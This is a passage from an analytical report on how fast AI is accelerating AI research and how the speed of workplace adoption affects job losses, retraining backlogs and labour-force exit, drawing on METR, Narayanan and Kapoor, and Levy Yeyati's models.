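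Agents do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often they completed its own research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents at OpenAI fail more than half the time on tasks that take a person an afternoon. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters who extend METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do. He also says the gap between forecasts and performance is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply.

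He is right about the level, but the rate is less clear. In both March and October, agents' success rate was about ten percentage points lower on tasks twice as long. Between those months, it rose by more than 20 points on tasks of either length. On a crude reading, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate doubled about twice in seven months, close to METR's pace. Agents may be improving quickly on work they usually fail at but slowly on work where an employer needs near certainty. OpenAI's researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so neither reading is secure.

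Agents' success depends on the type of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

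In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, though its *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In August, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less sure of this than before because its models were starting to reach the maximum scores on the tests it relied on.

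METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's report, published in November, is the best evidence so far that progress has accelerated. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. If that is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

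Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes several weaknesses in the report. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look faster. Taking everything into account, METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in this conclusion.

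Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If both answers were accurate and the newer model was no more than four ECI points ahead, productivity rose by at least 19% per point, above the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues say would sustain acceleration. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

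OpenAI asked its researchers a better question, which was what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A team of ten would therefore be about as happy with six people and agents as with ten people and none. This suggests that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far less than 12 times. (The two companies have different models and staff, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.)

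Evidence from outside the companies is weaker still. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined public records of progress on seven optimisation problems, such as compressing text and training small AI models, and found no clear acceleration. In one of them, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder reports that METR let six AI models try to improve on the volunteers' work, with up to $10,000 to spend. The AI models contributed little, whereas METR estimates that people would have made training about four percent faster for that money.

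Claude did much better on an internal Anthropic test of making training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Code that can be made 52 times faster starts with plenty of easy improvements available, whereas the volunteers had already found most of theirs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the lower branches. If the comparison is right, AI could speed up research a great deal at first and then much less, unless new models keep finding harder improvements.

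METR's finding doesn't settle whether acceleration will continue. Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. Suppose it has 56% of the strength needed to sustain itself, as the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies. When extra staff improve algorithms by 1%, the resulting better AI adds another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, up to a total of about 2.3%. As long as companies keep adding people and chips, algorithms would eventually improve more than twice as fast as without the feedback. But if companies stopped adding them, progress would slow.

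*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a "naive extrapolation" that leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. She thinks AI has already pushed the company past its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is twice the fastest earlier rate. Anthropic says only that it may cross the threshold imminently.

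The public may not find out until late whether progress is levelling off or accelerating. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and that someone looking only at released models can still argue that progress hasn't sped up, apart from one jump. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster too, but accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

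Even METR, which had access to the private data, published its findings late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the almost four months between those dates, the length of task that the best AI could complete roughly doubled.

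## Does slow adoption give society time even if capabilities rise fast?

Faster progress in AI capabilities will affect most people only when somebody puts AI to use, and firms often take years to do that well. Those years could give workers and governments more time to adapt than the speed of research suggests. But better AI may remove some causes of the delay, and competitors may avoid others.

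### Why firms are slow

For example, an insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to connect the AI to its records, which may be held in several old systems. It also has to measure how often the AI gets claims wrong and decide which claims a person must still approve. Its lawyers have to work out who pays when a bad decision ends up in court. The staff who used to settle claims have to learn to check the AI's decisions instead.

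Most of this work comes after an organisation decides to buy the technology. According to *The Deployment Wall* (2026), research on how technologies spread has found that most failures happen while an organisation is trying to make the technology work. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) found that pilot projects often produced useful lessons but went no further, because the organisations lacked the data systems, the expertise or clear lines of accountability. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms' use of ChatGPT, calls adoption "only the beginning of deployment".

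A model can become more capable at tasks without getting better at working inside an organisation. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that these are separate abilities. An agent might draft a perfect settlement without knowing that the manager who asked for it has no authority to approve it.

Electricity is the standard example of a long delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the floor to suit the work. The economist Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, cites Paul David's finding that the dynamo dates from the 1870s but American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around it.

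That half-century lag isn't fixed. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) agrees that general-purpose technologies need broad reorganisation, but notes that computers and communications raised productivity much faster than early steam power did.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will also spread slowly, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy.

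*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from research to social change into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan lists the stages in World Bank slides of the same title. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, but they tend to crowd into the same few ideas. Companies then build products, which need to be far more reliable than a demonstration. AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Next, individuals have to learn to use the products. Finally, organisations, laws and customs have to change, which often requires many people to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

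Better models speed up the early stages but don't change liability law. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the transformation to take decades even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view. Slow adoption may also hold back capabilities. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades.

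They also distinguish having access to AI from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors use AI, but often for routine tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures all predate the spread of AI agents, so they are better evidence that access and use can differ than of how much people use AI now.

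### Three replies

AI reaches firms over networks and computers they already have, whereas electricity needed power stations, wires and motors. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now deploy new capabilities instantly, but think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people and organisations still need time to change.

AI might also speed up its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the argument that very capable systems could adapt to an organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. An agent that could read the insurer's old records and write the software to connect them would remove much of the delay. If so, the delay depends on how capable AI is, and adoption may not stay slow as AI improves.

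This reply is weaker when adoption requires permission. Regulators may still have to approve the system, and courts may still hold the insurer liable for its mistakes. *Harder Than the Task* adds that an agent could get good at finding its way around an organisation without reliably following the rules, which would give employers a new reason to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can't overcome such external limits by improving its own design, though they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

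The third reply is that new firms can use AI without waiting for old ones to adopt it. A new insurer, for example, has no old systems to connect and no claims department to reorganise. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites evidence that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other startups of the same age. If such a firm takes an older insurer's customers, the older insurer's staff can lose their jobs before their employer has adopted AI. Their time to adapt ends when their employer automates or loses its business to a rival, whichever comes first.

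### How far adoption has come

Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and by then about 10% said yes. It then asked about "any business function" instead, and the figure jumped to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to the new wording rather than a surge in adoption, because the old question had missed AI use in areas such as marketing, administration and finance. Treating the two series as one would therefore overstate how fast adoption grew.

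Adoption sped up before the survey question was reworded. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two trend lines to the old series and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. He estimated the date of the break from the data, so he treats the result as exploratory. On the new question, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that adoption rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or about 6 percentage points a year. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI in 2031.

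The share of firms using AI understates the share of workers employed at those firms, because large firms adopt sooner. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that the 18% of firms using AI between November 2025 and January 2026 accounted for 32% of employment, though 57% of those firms used it in three or fewer business functions. In May, about 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

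Firms' plans give some warning of how quickly AI adoption will rise. A Federal Reserve (2026) note found that around 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months. By the end of June, adoption had reached about the level firms had planned. Six months' notice is useful to forecasters, but it is too short for a worker who needs two years to retrain.

Large companies have moved faster with AI agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That fits the electricity comparison, in which firms buy the technology years before they learn to profit from it. It would also fit a technology that never pays off for most of them, so the figure doesn't show how much change AI will eventually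 bring.

### What has happened to jobs?

Imas and colleagues review studies that found minimal changes in total earnings or hours across the whole workforce, but this evidence comes from before firms adopted agents.

Young workers are the exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Other studies reviewed by Imas and colleagues found smaller falls in junior employment, of 7.7% or more, and one found a 4.2% drop in starting pay. Employment and pay for senior staff held steady or rose. AI may not explain the whole gap, since employers tend to cut junior hiring first when they expect a bad year.

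The losses came mainly through reduced hiring. Reorganising a claims department takes years, but a manager can leave its junior posts empty straight away, perhaps because she expects AI to do the work eventually. Slow adoption therefore protects people who already have jobs better than people looking for their first one. A retraining scheme for laid-off workers would miss these young people.

### A rising tide

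Even if adoption is slow on average, it matters whether AI takes over work gradually or in sudden jumps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested which pattern holds, using 6,648 tasks from a US government database of occupations for which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 attempted them.

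People with at least six months' experience in the occupation scored the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. Across 60,845 evaluations, the models reached that level 60% of the time. They matched an average worker 49.7% of the time and did better 27% of the time. Success rates varied modestly between fields, from 49.8% in law to 69% in the written parts of installation and repair work.

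In a "crashing wave", AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a group of tasks within a short time. This can happen if success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, because a small improvement in the model then brings a new group of tasks within reach. Mertens and colleagues found a much gentler slope. A tenfold increase in task length lowered a 60% success rate by about 7 percentage points. The slope they report for METR's tasks, which are mostly about software and research, implies a fall of about 26 points from the same starting point.

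Mertens and colleagues call the pattern they found a "rising tide", in which AI improves at almost everything at once. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models went from 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They conclude that workers, firms and governments have several years to prepare. They add that workers will find it hard to escape by moving to other text-based work, because AI is improving at that too.

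Society does have time to adapt, but it could run out faster than "rising tide" suggests. Suppose employers won't let AI work unsupervised until it succeeds 95% of the time. If the study's trend continues, the best models would reach that level on 90-minute tasks in about 2031. The length of task that AI could complete at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, so tasks ten times as long would follow about nine months later. Employers would have little reason to automate fully for years, and could then automate short and long tasks almost together. In practice, employers have different standards, which would spread the change out.

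The study also leaves out much of what makes adoption slow. Each example had to contain all the information needed to do the task, and the models didn't have to open files or ask colleagues questions. Mertens and colleagues say that they measured capability and that the cost of fitting AI into real work could limit adoption, especially in small firms. They describe their projection as an upper bound because computing power may become harder to scale, but it would not be one if progress accelerated.

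### Gradual, then sudden

*Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, shows how smooth progress could still end in a sudden loss of jobs. Imas and colleagues distinguish an agent's competence (how well it does tasks) from its coordination (how well it works with others).

In their main example, a coder is excellent at coding and poor at writing, and a writer is the reverse. Each has a competence of 1.8 alone, but a team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. An AI with a competence of 3 would outperform each worker alone but not the team. That could be one reason AI does so well on tests of individual tasks while employment has barely changed.

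Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. In the example,

best number of workers = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1.

The best size is 6 when coordination is 0.75 and 34 when it is 0.95. The limit disappears as coordination approaches 1. The formula applies to teams of AI agents as well as to people.

Imas and colleagues then improve the AI in two ways, starting from different conditions. In one case, people and AI work in the same firm, and AI gets better at the tasks. The firm gradually replaces its human specialists until none are left. In the other, people and AI work in separate firms, and AI gets better at coordination. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, when all-AI firms undercut the human firms and all twelve lose their jobs at once. If progress in AI shifts the advantage from mixed firms to separate ones, unemployment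 in an economy could rise gradually and then jump.

The second case is a problem for anyone who relies on slow adoption, because the human firms never adopt AI and their employment looks healthy until they close. Pay might give an earlier warning. In the general version of the model, once AI-only firms are operating, human wages fall as those firms improve, and jobs disappear only when wages reach the least that people will accept. In practice, wages adjust less smoothly, so a government couldn't count on this signal, but it would learn more by watching both pay and employment than by watching employment alone.

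Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. In the model, "sudden" means that jobs disappear at a particular level of AI coordination. The model compares finished states of the economy and leaves out the time it takes to found a firm, obtain a licence or persuade customers to switch, so a sudden change in the model might take several years in reality.

Current AI teams also coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite estimates of 0.48 to 0.68 on the same scale, so doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 39% to 60%. The estimates ignore the value of finishing sooner, so they probably understate what AI teams are worth. Because the 0.85 threshold comes from invented numbers, the gap between it and these estimates can't be used to judge how close the real economy is to a jump. Imas and colleagues suggest that researchers measure how output grows as more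 copies of an AI work together, since tests of individual tasks would miss the change.

### When can people rely on the delay?

A delay in adoption is most dependable when better AI can't remove its cause and new firms face it too. The main causes compare roughly as follows.

| Cause of delay | Could better AI remove it? | Does it hold back new firms too? |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes too many mistakes | Yes | Yes |
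| Old records and software | Mostly | No |
| Existing staff and routines must change | Partly | Mostly not |
| The law requires a qualified person to decide | No | Yes |
| Customers insist on dealing with a person | Partly | Yes |

Only the legal requirement passes both tests, and the delay it creates lasts only until the law is repealed. A long legal delay can also make the eventual change more sudden. Suppose AI becomes able to do another 5% of a profession's work each year, but a law keeps it out for ten years. If the legislature then repeals the law, half the work is open to automation at once. Forecasters call this unused potential an overhang. The profession has gained ten years, but if its members spend them assuming the law will last, they will face a faster change than if AI had arrived gradually.

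None of these delays slows an attacker who has a new AI tool. They do give some workers time, and a pharmacist whose signature is required by law can expect a good deal of notice before AI replaces her. A freelance writer can't expect that much, because each client can switch to AI without reorganising anything. Imas and colleagues report that the number of jobs on online freelance platforms and the pay for them fell soon after generative AI arrived.

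## Why can the same amount of automation do more harm when it comes faster?

Automating the same jobs in five years instead of thirty displaces far more people each year, perhaps more than the economy can retrain at once. The rest have to wait to retrain. Some of them may stop looking for work, and they might not start again when displacement slows.

In *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati builds a mathematical model of this argument. He holds fixed how many jobs AI eventually takes and changes only the speed. This separates the effect of speed from the effect of total job losses more cleanly than most forecasts do, though several of his results depend on assumptions that are hard to defend.

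### Job losses at their peak

In the model, AI can take over routine jobs but not non-routine ones. Routine jobs make up a share ī of all jobs, and AI eventually takes every one of them. Adoption follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped: slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. If a is the fraction of this automation that has already happened, the share of workers who lose their jobs each year is

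ī × κ × a × (1 − a),

where κ (kappa) is the speed of adoption. The product a × (1 − a) is largest when automation is half complete, and then equals a quarter, so job losses peak at īκ/4 a year. Doubling κ doubles the peak but leaves the total at ī. Automation goes from 10% to 90% complete, the middle 80% of the change, in about 4.4/κ years.

The next example is hypothetical. It borrows this curve from Levy Yeyati, but the other numbers and the arithmetic are not his. In it, AI automates 30% of jobs, and the country can move at most 2% of its workers into new jobs each year. Displaced workers wait their turn for a new job without giving up.

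| Time for the middle 80% | κ | Peak job losses a year | Largest backlog | Longest wait | Time to clear the largest backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.15 | 1.1% of workers | None | None | None |
| 10 years | 0.44 | 3.3% | 5% of workers | 2.7 years | 5 years |
| 5 years | 0.88 | 6.6% | 14% | 7 years | 8 years |

On the 30-year path, job losses never reach 2% a year, so there is a place for everyone who loses a job. On the five-year path, losses exceed 2% a year for about five and a half years, by the end of which 14% of all workers are waiting for a place. Anyone who joins the queue at that point waits seven years, and the backlog takes about eight years to clear.

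More time helps only up to a point. If the middle 80% takes more than about 16 and a half years, peak job losses stay below 2% and no backlog forms. Slowing the change from five years to 17 would therefore spare millions of people a long wait, but slowing it further, to 30 years, would bring no added benefit in this example, where waiting is the only harm.

Adding retraining places early also keeps the backlog smaller. If the country had places for 4% of workers a year from the start, the backlog on the five-year path would peak at about 5% of workers, and that backlog would clear in under three years. If the country waited until the backlog peaked to double its places, 14% of workers would already be waiting, and the backlog would take another four years to clear. Levy Yeyati likewise argues that retraining institutions do far more good if governments build them before job losses peak.

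### Retrain or give up

Everyone of working age in Levy Yeyati's model is in one of four groups:

- people in routine jobs that AI has not yet taken
- people in non-routine jobs
- unemployed people, who are retraining and looking for work
- people who have given up and left the labour force for good

An unemployed worker can leave unemployment in two ways. She may retrain successfully and get a non-routine job, which happens at a rate of 20% a year in the simulations. Or she may give up trying to get one, after weighing the pay she could expect and the strain of competing for a place against what she would have otherwise, such as informal work or time at home.

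Levy Yeyati approximates these decisions with a simple formula. Unemployed people give up at a yearly rate of

0.02 + 0.12 × congestion − 0.15 × wage,

or zero if the result is negative. The wage is non-routine pay relative to its starting level of 1. Congestion is the number of people losing their jobs divided by the number retraining successfully. At the starting wage, nobody gives up until congestion passes about 1.1. If three people lose their jobs for every one who retrains, unemployed people give up at a rate of 23% a year, which is faster than they retrain.

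Faster adoption has two effects that make people give up. It raises the ratio of newcomers to successes, and it sends retrained workers into the same non-routine jobs at about the same time, which lowers pay there and makes retraining less attractive.

Firms have little reason to take this into account. In the hypothetical example, once there is a queue, each further 1% of workers who lose their jobs adds half a year to the wait of everyone behind them. The firm that lays them off saves their wages but pays nothing for the delay it causes to workers laid off by other firms. Levy Yeyati concludes that firms, left to themselves, will adopt AI faster than is best for society.

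### Results

Levy Yeyati simulates AI taking 35% of jobs at two different speeds. The middle 80% of the change takes about 29 years on the slow path and a little over four on the fast one.

| | Slow (κ = 0.15) | Fast (κ = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which job losses peak | 20 | 3 |
| Peak job losses a year | 1.3% of workers | 8.8% |
| Share still in the labour force, long run | 93.2% | 85.3% |
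| Share in non-routine jobs, long run | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Non-routine wage, long run (start = 1) | 0.796 | 0.846 |

Unemployment rises and then falls on both paths, but it peaks higher on the fast one. On the slow path, about a fifth of the people who lose their jobs to AI leave the labour force, compared with about two fifths on the fast path.

For the first 33 years, more people have non-routine jobs on the fast path, because they lost their routine jobs sooner and so retrained sooner. After that, more people have them on the slow path, where fewer gave up. Wages do the reverse. Non-routine pay is lower under fast adoption for 33 years and then higher, because fewer people are left to compete for the jobs. A government that looked only at average pay could mistake this for success. (The abstract has the wages the wrong way round, and the edition of *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026) that the Inter-American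 Development Bank published in April repeats the slip.)

One chart in the paper counts only pay from non-routine jobs. By that measure, total pay since the start of automation is higher on the fast path until about year 76. A routine job lasts about 20 years on average on the slow path and three on the fast one, and the chart leaves out the pay from those extra 17 years. Counting it would almost certainly eliminate the fast path's early lead.

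To find the best speed, Levy Yeyati adds up the economy's output over time, giving later years less weight, and subtracts a cost for each year that someone spends unemployed or out of the labour force. Faster adoption brings output forward but can't increase the amount of work that AI eventually does, so each further increase in speed adds less, while the costs keep rising. With his numbers, the best speed (κ) is 0.36, at which the middle 80% of adoption takes about 12 years. He compares this with an "illustrative" market speed of 0.90, at which it takes about five years.

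Even at the model's best speed, 10.7% of the working-age population leaves the labour force for good, which is nearly a third of the people who lose their jobs to AI. That speed is still best in the model because the benefit of getting the output sooner outweighs this loss. Better retraining raises the best speed, so Levy Yeyati recommends that governments invest in retraining and then let adoption speed up. He thinks protecting workers in this way makes faster adoption possible, contrary to the common view that it requires slowing technology down.

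### How much rests on the assumptions?

The figure of 0.36 depends heavily on how harmful it is to leave the labour force. Levy Yeyati treats a year out of it as five times as harmful as a year of unemployment, apart from the lost output. If the two were equally harmful, he says, the best speed might be no lower than the market's. In his table of calibration targets, he proposes setting the harm of leaving so that the model matches the "observed" gap between the market speed and the best one. But nobody can observe the best speed, which itself depends on that harm.

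The market speed is no better supported. Levy Yeyati estimates κ at 0.3 to 0.6, based on surveys of AI adoption. His fast path and his illustrative market speed are both well above that range, but his best speed is within it. So the model gives a reason to expect firms to move too fast, but the calibration doesn't show that they are.

The model leaves out how AI could raise wages by making the economy more productive. That is why non-routine wages end up 15% to 20% below where they started, which is an odd result for a technology that does a third of the work. Levy Yeyati accepts that the model therefore overstates the fall in wages, the number of people who give up and the case for intervention.

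By his fuller wage equation, non-routine pay would end up roughly where it began if output rose by about 41% on the slow path or 28% on the fast one. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid progress to raise annual growth by about one percentage point. That extra growth would take 34 years to produce the 41% increase and 25 years to produce the 28% increase, which is nearly soon enough on the slow path but about twenty years too late on the fast one. Fast adoption would look much better if the gains came as quickly as the automation, but firms that buy a new technology often wait years for the gains.

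Levy Yeyati describes retraining capacity as finite, but his model has no fixed number of places. In the model, a fifth of the unemployed retrain each year, so if the number of unemployed people triples, the number who retrain triples too.

The formula for giving up is stranger. Multiplying the rate by the number of people waiting gives, at the starting wage,

people giving up each year = 0.6 × new job losses − 0.13 × people waiting.

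For a given number of new job losses, fewer people give up when the queue is longer. This is because congestion is measured by comparing newcomers with successes, and a longer queue produces more successes. Levy Yeyati concedes in his later work that the measure can fall while many people are still unemployed. The measure doesn't fit well with his account of workers who get discouraged when they see a long queue.

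The conclusion does not depend on the formula. Suppose people in the backlog give up at a rate of 10% a year in the hypothetical example with a hard limit of 2% a year. On the five-year path, about 6% of all workers would leave the workforce for good, or a fifth of those who lost their jobs. On the 30-year path nobody would, because there is no backlog. A real country is probably somewhere between the two models, because it can add course places, though not immediately, and many people find new jobs without a course.

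The eight-point gap in participation is permanent in the model because nobody grows old. People who give up stay out of the labour force forever, and no young workers replace them. The wage crossing comes after 33 years, when a person who lost her job at 45 would be close to 80. In reality, her loss would be permanent, but the gap would shrink as her generation retired.

People may also be less likely to give up than Levy Yeyati assumes. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labour market in which AI workers, at 70% of the human wage, apply for the same jobs as people. In the period when AI arrives, unemployment is 8.3 percentage points higher than it would have been without AI, and in the next period it is 9.1 points higher. By the middle of the simulation, the gap has narrowed to 2.9 points, because firms expand and take people back. Of the people firms dismiss, 94%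 eventually find work again.

The recovery is only partial. The gap widens again to 4.5 points by the end of the simulation, when only about 82% of the dismissed workers have jobs. AI applies for openings several times as often as people do and gets many of them, so even when the simulation bans dismissals, people lose about 40% as many jobs to AI as they do when dismissals are allowed. Levy Yeyati's case for permanent exit rests partly on evidence from American towns that lost jobs to Chinese imports, and that evidence is a better guide than either simulation.

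Two transitions of the same length can have very different peaks in unemployment. If a third of the job losses on the hypothetical 30-year path came in a single year, 10% of all workers would lose their jobs that year, and at least 8% would still be waiting for new work at the end of it. The model by Imas and colleagues allows for such a spike. Mertens and colleagues found gradual progress, which makes a sudden jump in capability less likely but is weak evidence against a sudden jump in layoffs.

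### Older workers

The people who lose their jobs also differ in how easily they can start again. In a companion paper, *Too Old to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) splits them into young and old. Older workers retrain successfully at 60% of the rate of younger ones, and at the same wage and congestion they are more likely to give up. An older workforce therefore loses more people for good at any given speed of automation, and speeding up does more additional harm when more of the workers are old.

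The best speed, κ, falls from 0.36 to about 0.28, so the middle 80% of the change takes nearly 16 years instead of 12. Much of this drop comes from Levy Yeyati's value judgement that an older worker's exit is 50% worse than a younger one's, which he says is what lowers the best speed. His numbers are also inconsistent. In the text, the best speed rises from 0.154 when 30% of the displaced workers are young to 0.263 when 75% are, yet it is 0.28 at 55%, which should fall between the two. One of his charts shows 0.35 at 75%. An older workforce probably does need more time, but we can't tell from the paper how much more.

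So far, AI seems to have hurt young workers most. Levy Yeyati argues that older workers can still make up more of those who never work again, even if the young lose more jobs at first. In an extension of the model, AI takes junior tasks early and work that needs experience later. If that is right, today's figures for young workers are a poor guide to who will suffer lasting harm.

An ageing population is a weak reason for a country to rush automation. Levy Yeyati looked for the conditions under which starting early, before workers get any older, would certainly be better than waiting. He found that realistic numbers fall short of those conditions by a factor of more than 50, though this doesn't prove that waiting is better. Ageing also makes retraining harder to pay for. He cites an OECD projection that spending on pensions, health and care will rise by more than six percentage points of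 GDP in the average member country by 2060, and this spending competes with training budgets.

### New kinds of work

In the main model of Levy Yeyati's *Too Fast to Adjust*, AI creates no new tasks for people. An extension adds new tasks, which appear along a second logistic curve with its own speed. When they appear faster, fewer people give up and the best speed of adoption is higher.

The number of new tasks matters as well as how quickly they come. Based on the main simulations, new tasks would have to employ at least 18.5% of the working-age population on the fast path to stop non-routine pay from falling, and at least 26.5% on the slow path, where more people retrain. By comparison, job titles that US statisticians added between 2000 and 2018 accounted for about 10% of work in 2018, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). Enough new tasks could well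 appear in thirty years, but it is hard to see how they would in five unless AI itself helps people create them.

Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, build that possibility into their model. In it, AI lets existing businesses do the same work with fewer hours of paid labour and makes new products easier to start. In their main test, AI uses computing power 50% more efficiently, and part of the effort of starting a project falls by a quarter. They compare getting the efficiency gain all at once with spreading it over about seven years.

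| | Sudden | Over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in paid hours | 4.58%, immediately | 0.23%, in year 4 |
| Largest fall in real wages | 9.23% | 0.10% |
| Paid hours back to normal | Year 3 | Year 7 |
| Paid hours after 15 years | 0.32% higher | 0.32% higher |

The sudden gain causes a fall that is about 20 times as deep but shorter. If both falls are roughly triangular, the sudden gain eliminates about 7% of a year's paid work in total, and the gradual one less than 1%.

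The difference arises because a company can cut the labour in each product straight away but needs time to find customers for extra output. When Esposito and Zhang let existing businesses expand at once in their model, even the sudden gain lowers paid hours by only 0.07%. When they never let existing products expand, hours take 11 years to recover. Retraining plays no part in these results, so the model gives a second reason to expect harm from speed, independent of Levy Yeyati's queue.

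The two models differ on what happens afterwards. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a faster change makes the dip deeper but leaves the economy in the same place after 15 years. This is partly because, in their model, a single household supplies all the work and nobody can become detached from the labour market. A 4.58% fall in hours could mean that everyone works just under two hours less in a 40-hour week, or that one worker in 22 loses her job. People might even welcome the shorter week, but the problem Levy Yeyati describes begins when workers lose their jobs.

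Esposito and Zhang also checked their model against American payrolls up to the first quarter of 2026. They found nothing close to a 4.58% fall, and no clear difference between industries more and less exposed to AI. They conclude that no sudden gain of that size has arrived, but acknowledge that their seven-year path would look the same in these data as no effect. The data end before the much more capable agents of late 2026, so a sudden gain could still come.

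The adoption figures they cite allow a rough check on Levy Yeyati's κ. The share of American firms using AI rose from 17% in November 2025 to 24% in October 2026. If every firm eventually adopts it along a logistic curve, κ is about 0.47, and adoption takes a little over nine years to rise from 10% to 90%. That is faster than either of his best speeds and about half his illustrative market speed. But two data points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and a firm can use AI to write advertisements without replacing anybody, so job losses may happen much more slowly.

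### Lost customers

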